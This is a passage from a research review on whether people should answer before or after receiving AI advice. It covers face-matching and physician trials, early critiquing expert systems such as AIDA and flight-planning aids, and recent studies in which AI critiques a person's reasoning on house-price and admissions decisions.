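| In 258 decisions where the AI was wrong | 73 | 97 |
| In 3,182 decisions where the AI was right | 192 | 138 |
| **In all 3,440 decisions** | **265** | **235** |

In this study, people who answered first made more errors when the AI was wrong and fewer when it was right, and both differences were significant. This is the reverse of what was expected, which was that answering first would protect people from the AI's errors but might lead them to reject some good advice. In 66 of the 97 errors made when the AI was wrong, the person's first answer had the same mistake as the AI's, so nothing prompted the person to reconsider. In the other 31, the person gave up a correct answer.

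People made 73 errors when they saw the AI's wrong answers from the start, not many more than the 66 they made before seeing any advice. Seeing the wrong answers first seems to have done little harm, so answering first had little harm to prevent. Perhaps people could easily check the AI's answers because both faces stayed on the screen. Each participant saw only three wrong AI answers in each arrangement, so the result could differ in a larger sample.

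When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 59% of cases when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, the estimates were 34% and 20%. The participants' d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with 0.4 across those datasets. A second opinion can therefore work well when people are good at the task themselves, although the experiment can't show whether answering first is why these participants judged the advice well.

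The other two experiments let people choose when to get help. In one, 80 participants could ask for the AI's answer and did so for 27% of the pairs. They tended to follow the answers they asked for. When they did not ask, they did better on the pairs that the AI got wrong and worse on those it got right. Overall accuracy did not differ from accuracy with automatic advice.

In the other experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could also ask for a rating of how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs, and followed the AI less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues conclude that later information can reduce over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. But participants chose when to ask for the rating, probably when they already doubted the AI, so the rating may not have caused their scepticism. The experiment also did not vary when the AI's answer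 appeared.

### Physicians and a diagnostic assistant

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of the two orders in medicine. It reports a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group had written them.

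The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, and commented on both, so it combined a second opinion with a critique. The 43 physicians in the second-opinion group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The 27 physicians in the advice-first group gave the case to the AI at the start and could ask for the comparison later.

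The analysis covered 254 cases. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's advice first and 82% when they saw it as a second opinion, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, where positive values favour advice first). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

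The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, because the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again. Physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the earlier trial that Sánchez discussed, which used the same six cases. Everett and colleagues credit their system's collaborative design for the larger gain, but their participants were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Only 8% never had, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

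The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would determine a patient's care. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on this part than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, and the statistical test treated the cases as independent even though most physicians contributed several, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It is still evidence against the idea that answering first improves physicians' decisions.

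In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after the physician saw the AI's response and fell in 12 (8%). All but one of the falls were by a single point out of four. The score could not rise in 61 cases because the physician already had all four points. The 8% does not measure how often physicians switched to wrong advice, because the AI may have been right in some of those cases and the physician may have revised badly.

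The two groups differed in ways other than order. The AI tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians whose answers it had seen, so the second-opinion group received less independent advice. In that group, 14 of the 43 physicians never wrote to the AI beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 in the advice-first group. Either difference could explain part of the advice-first group's advantage.

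The AI was more accurate than the physicians, so the trial mostly tested whether they would accept good advice. It provides little evidence about how they would respond to an AI that was often wrong. The figures come from a June 2025 preprint. *Clinician-AI collaboration* (2026), a notice for a seminar with three of the trial's authors, refers to a study in *npj Digital Medicine*.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar reluctance to accept advice among 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This last result is a possible drawback of answering first that accuracy scores don't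 capture, because in a real clinic the colleague might have caught a mistake.

### When the first answer is biased

Asking people to answer first may strengthen a mistake they already tend to make. Joaquin (2023) tested this with conservatism bias in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia. People with this bias change their opinions in the right direction when they receive new information, but not by enough. For example, an investor might barely adjust her view of a company after a surprising earnings report.

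Participants made investment decisions without advice, with accurate algorithmic advice from the start, or with the same advice after an initial decision. Those who had the advice from the start showed less conservatism than either other group. Those who decided first did not do significantly better than people who had no advice.

Suppose an investor expects a profit of $1.00 per share, and new information should raise her estimate to $1.20. She raises it only to $1.08, then sees the algorithm's estimate of $1.20. Joaquin cites earlier research finding that people typically move about 20% to 30% of the way towards advice. If she moves 25% of the way, she ends at $1.11, little more than halfway from $1.00 to $1.20. Conservatism has affected her estimate twice, because she underreacted first to the news and then to the advice.

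The experiment used only accurate advice, so it could not show any benefit from resisting the algorithm. It is useful mainly for showing that a person's independent judgement can bias how they weigh later advice. The same could happen in medicine if a physician settled too early on a common disease and then distrusted the AI's suggestion of a rare one.

### Which errors matter more

These results make more sense if answering first reduces the AI's influence without making people much better at judging its answers. People then adopt fewer of the AI's errors but also correct fewer of their own. For a decision with two possible answers, we can calculate which effect is larger.

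Suppose that answering first lowers both switch rates by the same number of percentage points, *d*. With advice first, the switch rate here means the share of answers that the AI's advice changes, as estimated from a control group. People then keep more right answers in cases where only they are right, and more wrong answers in cases where only the AI is right. Cases where both are right make no difference, so:

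Change in final accuracy = *d* × (human accuracy − AI accuracy)

If people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 87% of the time and *d* is 15 percentage points, answering first lowers final accuracy by 1.8 points. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, answering first raises accuracy by about 2.3 points. Unlike the calculations in the previous section, these results don't depend on the person and the AI making errors independently.

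Whether answering first helps in an experiment therefore depends partly on how good the AI is. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI outscored the physicians, and those who saw its advice first did slightly better than those who answered first. In Joaquin's experiment, the advice was always accurate, so people could only gain by following it more. An experiment favors answering first much more when a third of the AI's answers are wrong, as in the one by Agudo and colleagues.

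With a better-performing AI, answering first can help only if it sufficiently widens the gap between how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they switch when it is wrong. The veterinary radiologists became less willing to agree with the AI in both cases, which suggests general caution. In the face-matching experiment, people who answered first did worse when the AI was wrong. Neither result shows the selective caution that would make answering first clearly better.

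Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Kokje and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's advice after people answer may suit passport control and healthcare, where more scepticism seems preferable to more automation bias. But a missed cancer is equally dangerous whether the radiologist rejected the AI's correct warning or accepted its incorrect all-clear. A hospital would need to know which happens more often before choosing the order on safety grounds.

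### Anchoring, commitment or extra thought

There are three common explanations for why order might matter. One is that people anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first. Another is that people who have already given an answer are reluctant to change it. The third is that people who work through the case on their own know it better and can judge the AI's answer more critically.

The anchoring and commitment explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that people will follow the AI more when its answer comes first, whether it is right or wrong. The extra-thought explanation predicts that people who answer first will reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, participants had read the evidence and mostly judged it correctly, yet many gave up their judgement as soon as the AI disagreed. This counts against strong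 versions of both the commitment and extra-thought explanations.

Older studies of advice from other people separate the explanations better, and Joaquin reviews several of them. In an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley (1995), participants answered two-choice questions about business. Their final choices matched the advice about equally often in both orders, 88% with advice first and 86.5% when they answered first. But those who answered first were right more often, so they chose better when to follow the advice, as we would expect if answering first made them think more. The advisers knew no more than the people they advised, however, so the result may not apply to an AI that performs better than its user.

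The simple anchoring account doesn't fully explain what Rader and colleagues (2015) found when they asked people to estimate the ages of strangers in photographs. When the advice was typical of what other people had guessed, people who saw it first gave final estimates further from it than people who answered first and then revised. The researchers suggest that people who start with someone else's number ask themselves whether the truth is higher or lower, and then move away from that number. Answering first helped mainly when the advice was far from what most people would have said. People who saw such advice first stayed closer to it and were less accurate than those who had answered first. Across a wide range of advice, the two orders were about equally accurate, and both were better than no advice.

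There is also evidence that people give their own opinions too much weight. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in various foods. Some participants saw other people's estimates without knowing what the food was, so they had no opinion of their own. Their estimates were more accurate than those of people who knew the food, made an initial estimate and then revised it. Doctors can't diagnose patients without information about them, but the experiment shows how much good advice people can disregard once they have their own view.

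Seeing advice first may also make people too confident in it. In an experiment by Koehler and Beauregard (2006), people estimated the years of historical events. Those who saw the advice first gave answers closer to it and were more confident that it was accurate. They seem to have treated their own estimates as independent support for the advice, even though the advice had shaped those estimates. A clinician who agrees that a mass is benign after seeing the AI's answer could be making the same mistake if she counts her view as a second opinion.

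*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that what people have read before they see the AI's output matters more than whether they have stated an opinion. In the study, 278 people read descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and rated each one. For each product, they then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or a selection of reviews, and rated it again. Finally, they saw whichever they had not yet seen and gave a last rating. The researchers made some summaries agree with the reviews and others conflict with them.

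The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Everyone had rated the product before seeing the summary, so stating an opinion first did not stop the summary from influencing them. The summary probably had less influence after the reviews because people who had read the customers' own words needed it less or trusted it less. Commitment to the earlier ratings doesn't explain the difference, since it should also have weakened the reviews when they came last.

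This task had no right answer, so the study measures influence and can't show whether people made better choices. People also judged that influence poorly. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Surveys asking clinicians whether the AI affected their decision would probably underestimate its effect in the same way.

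There is little direct evidence that answering first makes professionals think more. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the second-opinion physicians spent only about a minute longer on each case than the advice-first physicians, even though they had to answer and then revise. They were also no better at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer took no longer than those who did not. A required first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, meant to make people think before they accept the AI's output, but a busy professional can meet the requirement by writing down her first impression.

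## What did earlier computer systems that criticised experts' decisions achieve?

Long before language models could comment on a person's reasoning, programmers built critiquing systems, which review a decision the user has already proposed. In the best-known experiment, blood-bank technologists who used such a system misdiagnosed far fewer cases than technologists who had no help. The experiment did not test whether ordinary advice would have worked as well, and little other research from the period did.

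### Why programmers turned to critiquing

Early medical expert systems applied rules that specialists had supplied. A doctor described the patient, and the program returned a diagnosis or a treatment. If the doctor already had a different treatment in mind, she had to give it up or override the program.

In two projects from 1983, the doctor proposed a plan first and the computer then criticised it. Perry Miller's ATTENDING took a description of the patient, the planned operation and the anaesthetist's plan, and returned several paragraphs on the plan's risks and alternatives. Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments, to criticise doctors' plans. Doctors had found it annoying to override ONCOCIN when their own plan differed only slightly from its recommendation.

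Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, gives further reasons for the change. Doctors may accept a program more readily if they remain in charge. Specialists often disagree about the best treatment, and a program that evaluates a doctor's proposal doesn't have to choose between them. A critiquing program can also be useful when it covers only part of a problem, whereas a program that recommends treatments needs fairly complete knowledge to be usable. These are reasons to expect doctors to use a critiquing program, but not evidence of whether they would notice when its criticism was wrong.

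Hagglund distinguishes two ways of producing a critique. An analytical critic checks parts of the user's plan against its rules. A differential critic works out its own solution and compares the user's plan with it. Suppose a doctor proposes a beta-blocker for a patient with high blood pressure and asthma. An analytical critic needs only a rule that these drugs can narrow the airways of people with asthma. A differential critic selects a drug for the patient and, if the doctor's choice is different, has to determine whether the difference matters.

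*Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes the software that does this. Its difference analyser compares the two solutions, selects the differences worth interrupting the user for, and searches for an explanation that keeps as much of the user's plan as possible. Its dialogue generator then turns the result into text, which at the time meant filling in sentences a programmer had written in advance.

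Both methods can fail. If a differential critic chooses the wrong drug, it may criticise a sound plan. An analytical critic with no rule about doses will not warn the user about a dose that is ten times too high, which could lead to an omission error. Silverman and Wenig estimate that most grammar checkers of the time, for example, eliminated only about 25% of grammatical errors, and they advise designers never to expect a program to replace human critics completely.

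### Criticism before, during and after the task

Barry Silverman, an engineer at George Washington University, thought most critiquing systems gave their comments too late. He divided comments into influencers, which are meant to prevent errors before or during the task, and debiasers, which are meant to correct them during or after it. Hints, worked examples and suggested wordings are influencers. A debiaser points out an error, explains why it is wrong, and usually proposes a repair.

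His largest system used both. It helped US Army staff at 17 sites write papers that set out what new equipment had to achieve. The writers tended to focus on technical details and neglect how soldiers would use the equipment in the field. Before a writer stated a requirement for a satellite communications system, the program could show requirements from successful past papers. If the writer then listed successful receptions and transmissions as separate measures, the program flagged these as too specific for senior decision-makers and proposed "communications successfully completed" instead. The writer could accept, edit or reject the proposal.

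Silverman and Mezher (1992), in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, complain that existing critic programs were too limited and often frustrated users because they commented only after the expert had finished. Their complaint is based partly on a program that checked where engineers had placed antennas on a ship. That evidence is thin, because it consists of the reactions of four supervisors who tried the program.

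Silverman's graduate students ran larger experiments. In one series, 145 people solved problems that seemed to need only common sense but required probability theory. Criticism after the task was almost never enough on its own, although it became more useful as the problems got harder. In another series, 70 people had to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers. People usually test sequences that fit their guess, although they would learn more from sequences that could refute it. Participants who received hints beforehand and criticism as they worked did far better than those who received criticism only at the end. The students found no evidence that the late criticism helped anyone.

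These results favour early help, but the help was designed to be right. Silverman and Wenig don't report testing what people did when a hint was wrong. They also say that a suggested answer works as an anchor, meant to bias the user towards a good starting point. If the starting point is bad, an influencer could cause the same problem as giving advice first. Moving the criticism earlier may therefore remove some of the independence that makes critiquing attractive.

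They also distinguish experts who overlook a fact they know from those who never knew it, which helps to explain when criticism might cause over-reliance. An expert who has overlooked a fact can judge a reminder for herself, but one who never knew it has to learn it from the program and may have no way to tell whether it is correct.

Gerhard Fischer's group at the University of Colorado studied a program that criticised designs for computer interfaces. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design*, by Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues, reports that many users did not understand why the program's suggestions would help, and that these users tended to follow them whether or not they suited the design. Starting their own designs before receiving any criticism did not stop them from accepting it uncritically.

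The group also compared critics that users had to call up with critics that appeared automatically. People often called up the critic only when they thought they had finished, and by then a poor design took too much work to repair. In a later study with the same design software, an automatic critic was more effective because it detected problems early. But the group also found automatic comments could break a designer's concentration, especially when they concerned a small detail while the designer was thinking about the overall plan.

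Fischer and colleagues tried to reduce these interruptions by giving the critic more information about the user's goals. In their example, a kitchen designer places a dishwasher to the right of the sink. The program recommends the left side if the cook is left-handed, but the right side if the owners mainly want to sell the house, so even a sensible rule could give bad advice without this information.

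*Critiquing* (1996) presents TraumaTIQ, a program that evaluated physicians' plans for injured patients during treatment so that it could intervene before anything went wrong. Its evaluations helped to predict how human judges rated the cases, which suggests that its criticism was often relevant. This doesn't show whether physicians would treat patients better after reading the criticism.

### The blood-bank experiment

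Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues at Ohio State University tested whether criticism improved the decisions of medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. A patient with an antibody against one type of red cell can have a dangerous reaction to a transfusion of those cells. To find the antibody, a technologist mixes the patient's blood with several samples of red cells, sees which ones react, and rules out the antibodies that don't fit the pattern.

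The group's program, the Antibody Identification Assistant or AIDA, let technologists mark their conclusions on the screen as they would on paper. It checked the marks as they worked and commented when it detected a likely error. It looked for several kinds:

- ruling out an antibody when the test results did not justify it
- failing to rule out an antibody when the results did justify it
- reaching a conclusion without completing the usual checks
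- giving a final answer that did not fit the results or was very unlikely in advance

AIDA was therefore mostly an analytical critic. It could flag a faulty step long before the technologist reached a diagnosis, so she could correct the step before relying on it.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), technologists who used the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than a control group did (p < 0.000005). A fuller account followed in 1999. On three of the four cases, no one using the program gave a wrong diagnosis, but some people in the control group did.

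The remaining case, which AIDA's knowledge did not fit, tested brittleness, the tendency of a computer system to fail in situations its designers did not provide for. Some AIDA users gave a wrong diagnosis, but as a group they still did better than the control group. This is encouraging because an unsuitable program could have misled them. One possible reason is that the technologists were doing the analysis themselves, and many of AIDA's checks, such as whether the answer fitted the test results, remained useful. But this was a single case, and a critic could be wrong in many other ways.

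The control group had no decision support, so the experiment shows that criticism helped but not whether it helped more than advice would have. If the program had displayed the right antibody on the three cases it could handle, technologists who accepted its answer would also have made no mistakes on them. Comparing criticism with advice would have been more useful on the case the program could not handle, where criticism might have done less harm than a confident wrong answer.

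A separate pilot study comes closer to that comparison. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, an older paper that the journal posted online in 2020, Guerlain and colleagues gave 32 certified technologists one of two versions of a computer aid. One version completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologist's own analysis. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis than with the one that criticised theirs.

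This result supports the idea that people stay more alert when they do the analysis themselves. Someone who asks the computer to rule out antibodies has less reason to examine each reaction, and may not notice when the computer rules out the wrong one. But a computer that completes steps on request differs from one that recommends a diagnosis. We also can't calculate switch rates from the total number of errors, because it doesn't show how often technologists in either group accepted a wrong output.

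Criticism may also improve decisions by teaching people. The same researchers turned their work on antibodies into a tutoring program for students. In another study, which the journal posted online in 2020, Obradovich, Smith and colleagues report that none of 15 students solved a test case correctly at first, but 87% of answers were correct after an instructor taught them with the program. A control group of 15 used the program with its tutoring functions switched off and improved by 20%. The instructor may have contributed to the difference, but if practising technologists learn from a critic in the same way, they could keep some of the benefit when it is unavailable or has nothing useful to add.

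### Early suggestions in flight planning

Philip Smith also worked on experiments that show what can happen when a brittle system gives its suggestion at the start. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route because of bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each had one of three versions of a planning program:

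- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the version with suggestions on request, pilots could also specify how much turbulence and rain they would accept and ask for the shortest suitable route.
- In the automatic version, pilots had the same tools, but the program displayed a suggested route as soon as the task began.

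The program treated weather forecasts as certain. The researchers designed one of the four tasks around this weakness, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The program first suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that could have merged. A route further west was safer, but the program would suggest it only if pilots said they would accept light turbulence and rain.

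| Version of the program | Chose the poor eastern route | Drew up routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a NASA report on the research, describes this result as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. That is correct, but the counts were four pilots in one group of ten and one in the other. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

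Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion immediately worked out alternatives, more than in either other group. Several drew the western route but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then returned to the poor eastern route without considering how the storms around it might change. One pilot who chose the eastern route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

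These pilots had experience, alternatives and weather data, and they spent time on the problem, but they did not scrutinise the computer's route as they did their own. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots might have made the same mistake even if a designer who blamed blind trust had added a warning not to trust the computer.

An easier task shows more clearly how drawing a route could help. Every pilot chose to fly north of a storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes chose the program's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch their own. Six of the sketchers chose a route that stayed further from the storm. They had to draw it one leg at a time, which led them to zoom in on a point where the shorter route passed close to the forecast storm. Some then asked what would happen if the storm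 moved further than predicted. Most pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on a map of the whole country and saw no problem.

In this task all the routes were reasonable, so the extra caution did not improve the sketchers' decisions. In another task the sketchers did worse. Four of the ten flew south around a storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than flying north. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Nine of the ten pilots who could request suggestions went north, as did all ten who received them automatically.

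Even on the San Antonio flight, some pilots who drew their own routes chose poorly. One chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without the computer suggesting it, having picked each waypoint separately and never compared the two directions as a whole. Pilots appeared to think more about uncertainty because they explored the problem first, but this also meant they missed good routes that the computer could have found.

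Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the research to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They conclude that a recommendation early in a person's evaluation can change how that person understands the situation and which option they choose. They also explain that designers can't expect to remove brittleness entirely, because they fail to foresee some situations, simplify others to save time or money, misjudge how the system will behave, and make programming mistakes. Companies often rely on a human to catch the resulting errors, but an early suggestion can make that person less likely to catch them. The same problem arises with military planning aids.

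People can recognise that an aid is unreliable and still do worse because of it. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* reports that participants adjusted their trust to suit the system's reliability but still performed worse when the system was wrong, and suggests anchoring as a possible reason.

None of the three flight-planning programs criticised a pilot's judgement, so these experiments don't show that a critic would have prevented the errors. Layton and colleagues propose two ways to combine the computer's search with the pilot's attention. The computer could display the best route in each direction and let the pilot choose, or it could warn the pilot when a chosen route passes too close to a developing storm. The warning would be a safety-net alert, and it would need to account for uncertainty in the forecast, because a program that treated the forecast as certain would approve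 the same eastern route it had suggested.

### AsthmaCritic in general practice

Critiquing also reached ordinary medical practice. Doctors were unlikely to describe each patient to a separate program during a short appointment, so researchers in Rotterdam built critics that read the records doctors already kept. One of these, AsthmaCritic, compared the records of patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another long-term lung disease, with Dutch guidelines and gave the doctor comments on each patient. Kuilboer (2003) argues in her thesis, *AsthmaCritic*, that information has little effect on doctors unless it arrives when they need it, much as Fischer's group had found with designers.

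Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues (2006), in *Computed Critiquing Integrated into Daily Clinical Practice Affects Physicians' Behavior*, tested AsthmaCritic in a randomised trial with 40 general practitioners in 32 practices. One group used the system and the other worked as usual. Both had access to the same guidelines, on paper or in another form normally distributed by the Dutch College of General Practitioners, so the trial tested the effect of having the system apply the guidelines to individual patients.

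Doctors with AsthmaCritic measured their patients' breathing more often and recorded more of the results in a form the computer could read. They also saw patients aged 12 to 39 more often and prescribed them less cromoglycate, an older asthma drug. The researchers also counted prescriptions for three other types of drug, but the drop in cromoglycate was the only change in prescribing they reported. They conclude that the system affected monitoring more than treatment.

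That difference may reflect how hard each comment was for the doctor to follow. Adding a breathing test takes little effort and doesn't require her to admit a mistake, whereas changing a drug means reversing her own decision, perhaps one she made for reasons that are not in the record. A critic that reads only the record can't distinguish a mistake from a justified exception.

The AsthmaCritic trial is better evidence than the laboratory studies that working doctors will respond to criticism. But it measured doctors' actions rather than patients' health, which more tests and appointments may not improve. It also did not separate sound comments from unsuitable ones, so it can't show how often criticism led doctors to change a good decision.

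## Does criticising a person's reasoning work better than giving a second answer?

The critiquing programs of the 1980s and 1990s mostly applied rules supplied by specialists. Researchers have since used statistical models and language models to comment on people's reasons for a decision, and some have compared such comments with showing the AI's own answer. In the most direct comparison, criticism led people to make fewer of the same mistakes as the AI but also to miss more of its correct answers, and it did not detectably improve their accuracy.

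### Four responses to a loan decision

Suppose a loan officer wants to lend money to a café owner who has a good income and has never missed a repayment. An AI system predicts that the owner will default, mainly because its records show that debt repayments take up half her income. But the records are out of date. She paid off her largest debt last month, and the loan is safe.

The system could respond with a different answer, "reject". The officer then knows that the two answers conflict but not what in the application led to the system's answer, so she may have to go through the whole application again.

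The AI system could instead list the evidence for and against each option without choosing between them. The income and repayment record would count in favour of approval and the debts against it, and the officer would decide how much each matters.

An AI system could also ask a loan officer a question, such as "If an applicant has never missed a repayment, does it follow that she can afford another loan?" This gives the officer no new information, so it helps only if the officer knows, or can find out, what else to consider.

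Finally, it could object to the officer's reasons: "You relied on the applicant's income and repayment record but left out her debts, which take up half her income." Unlike a second answer or a list of evidence, this objection requires information about why the officer wants to approve the loan.

The objection is about one fact, which the officer can check by phoning the applicant. This ability to check is the main attraction of criticising reasons. But if she doesn't check, a specific and plausible objection might persuade her to turn down a good loan when a bare "reject" would not have.

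### Criticism of house-price predictions

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a system that makes this kind of objection. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for less than $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or more than $200,000. They saw eight facts about each house, including its age, living area and kitchen quality. After choosing a price category, they ticked the facts they had relied on and rated their confidence. The ticks recorded that someone had relied on a house's age, for example, but not whether she thought its age raised or lowered the price.

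A statistical model trained on past sales then estimated how likely the person's answer was, given only the facts she had ticked. It did this by averaging over the values that the other facts might take. To look for weaknesses in her reasoning, the system added or removed one fact at a time. For an added fact, it calculated:

Change in support = P(her answer | her reasons and the added fact) − P(her answer | her reasons)

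Suppose someone predicts a high price because of the living area and kitchen quality, and the model gives that answer a probability of 60%. If adding the house's age lowers the probability to 48%, the system would treat the argument as incomplete, because this 12-point drop exceeds its threshold of four percentage points. It treated a reason as unreliable if removing it raised the probability by more than four points. It also looked for the facts that most strongly supported a different price category, and mentioned that category if its probability exceeded one in three, the chance of guessing correctly.

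The conversation began with the person's reasons that were consistent with the model. When an argument was incomplete, the system then asked her how her confidence would change if she considered the missing fact. It showed the model's estimate only after she answered, followed by a figure calculated from past sales of houses with matching features. It handled unreliable reasons and alternative answers similarly, and she could revise her decision after each stage. All the messages came from fixed templates, and the system never showed which price category the model predicted.

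The 402 participants worked in one of four conditions: without AI, with the model's prediction and an explanation, with evidence for and against each price category, or with criticism of their reasons. Those with AI help made five predictions alone, ten with help and five more alone. They all gave an answer and reasons before seeing any AI output, so the experiment compared kinds of AI response while keeping the order of work the same. The second-opinion trials in the earlier section varied that order.

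People who saw the model's prediction agreed with it in 67% of the cases where it was wrong. People who received criticism never saw the prediction, but they reached the same wrong answer in 54% of those cases. However, they failed to match 28% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 20% among people who saw them. Both differences were significant. The model was right in 80% of cases, so per 100 decisions the criticism group shared about 2.5 fewer of its errors but missed about 6.3 more of its correct answers.

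People who saw the model's prediction or the evidence for each category were significantly more accurate than people who worked without AI. Those who received criticism did not differ significantly in accuracy from any other group.

Criticism seems to reduce over-reliance largely by giving the AI less influence. When people's first answer differed from the model's prediction, they switched to the prediction in 24% of cases after criticism and in 41% after seeing the prediction directly. The gap between how often they agreed with right and wrong predictions was wider with criticism, at about 18 percentage points compared with 13, but the model was so accurate that the gap needed to be wider still to make up for people following it less often.

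Participants also found the criticism mentally demanding, rating it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among those who saw the model's prediction. Of the 102 who compared the two kinds of help, 75 would have preferred to see the prediction and 22 preferred the criticism. Some found the amount of information confusing or said it made them doubt their answers. The participants who received criticism also didn't become measurably better at making predictions on their own, unlike the students who learned to identify antibodies with a tutoring program and an instructor.

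Over-reliance fell only among people who said they knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI, or had a degree. The researchers divided participants in several ways, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the result for people who knew the market fits Silverman and Wenig's point that people who already know the subject find criticism easier to judge. Professionals might therefore benefit more than these participants did, although predicting house prices for a small bonus is a weak substitute for professional work.

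A language model could criticise reasons that people write in their own words, so they would not have to tick facts on a list. Reicherts and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, proposed a system of this kind, which builds on the person's reasoning instead of recommending a decision. Tian and colleagues argue that such feedback can be generic, or can sound plausible without matching how the facts relate to outcomes in the field. This is a reason for caution, but they did not test their system against a language model.

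### Arguing about each part of the decision

In Ma, Zheng and colleagues' *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), the AI challenged people's reasons and people could challenge the AI's. Participants predicted whether a university would admit applicants to graduate study. They entered how much each fact about an applicant, such as an exam score or recommendation letter, raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's figures and could discuss any of them. A statistical model supplied the figures, and the language model GPT-3.5 turned them into conversation.

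The AI's opinion could change as well. The language model scored the person's argument for clarity, logic, evidence and six other qualities, and the system then calculated:

New AI opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI opinion + *S* × human opinion] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to her chances, and the person thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.8, the two opinions count equally and the AI's new figure is +4. A well-phrased but mistaken argument could therefore move the AI away from a correct estimate. The result could be the same as that of sycophancy, though this is not quite sycophancy, since the AI was meant to respond to the quality of the argument.

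In the experiment, 153 participants either worked alone, received the AI's prediction with an explanation, or discussed the decision with the AI. Both groups with AI help gave their own answer first. People who discussed the decision were right in 59.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% for those who received only the prediction and explanation, a significant difference. They were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone.

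The researchers chose difficult applicants, for whom the AI was right only about half the time. This makes its results look very different from those of Tian and colleagues, although both studies found less over-reliance:

| | House prices: AI's prediction | House prices: criticism | Admissions: AI's prediction | Admissions: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions that were right | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
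| Wrong predictions that people ended up sharing | 67% | 54% | 65% | 47% |
| Right predictions that people failed to match | 20% | 28% | 29% | 32% |

If the rates in the lower two rows stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, discussion would improve on showing the prediction as long as the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. Criticism in the house-price task would do so only below about 62%, and perhaps lower, because people who rejected a wrong price category could still choose another wrong one. These thresholds are rough, because the rise in missed correct answers in the admissions study was not statistically significant and people would probably respond differently to an AI that was usually right.

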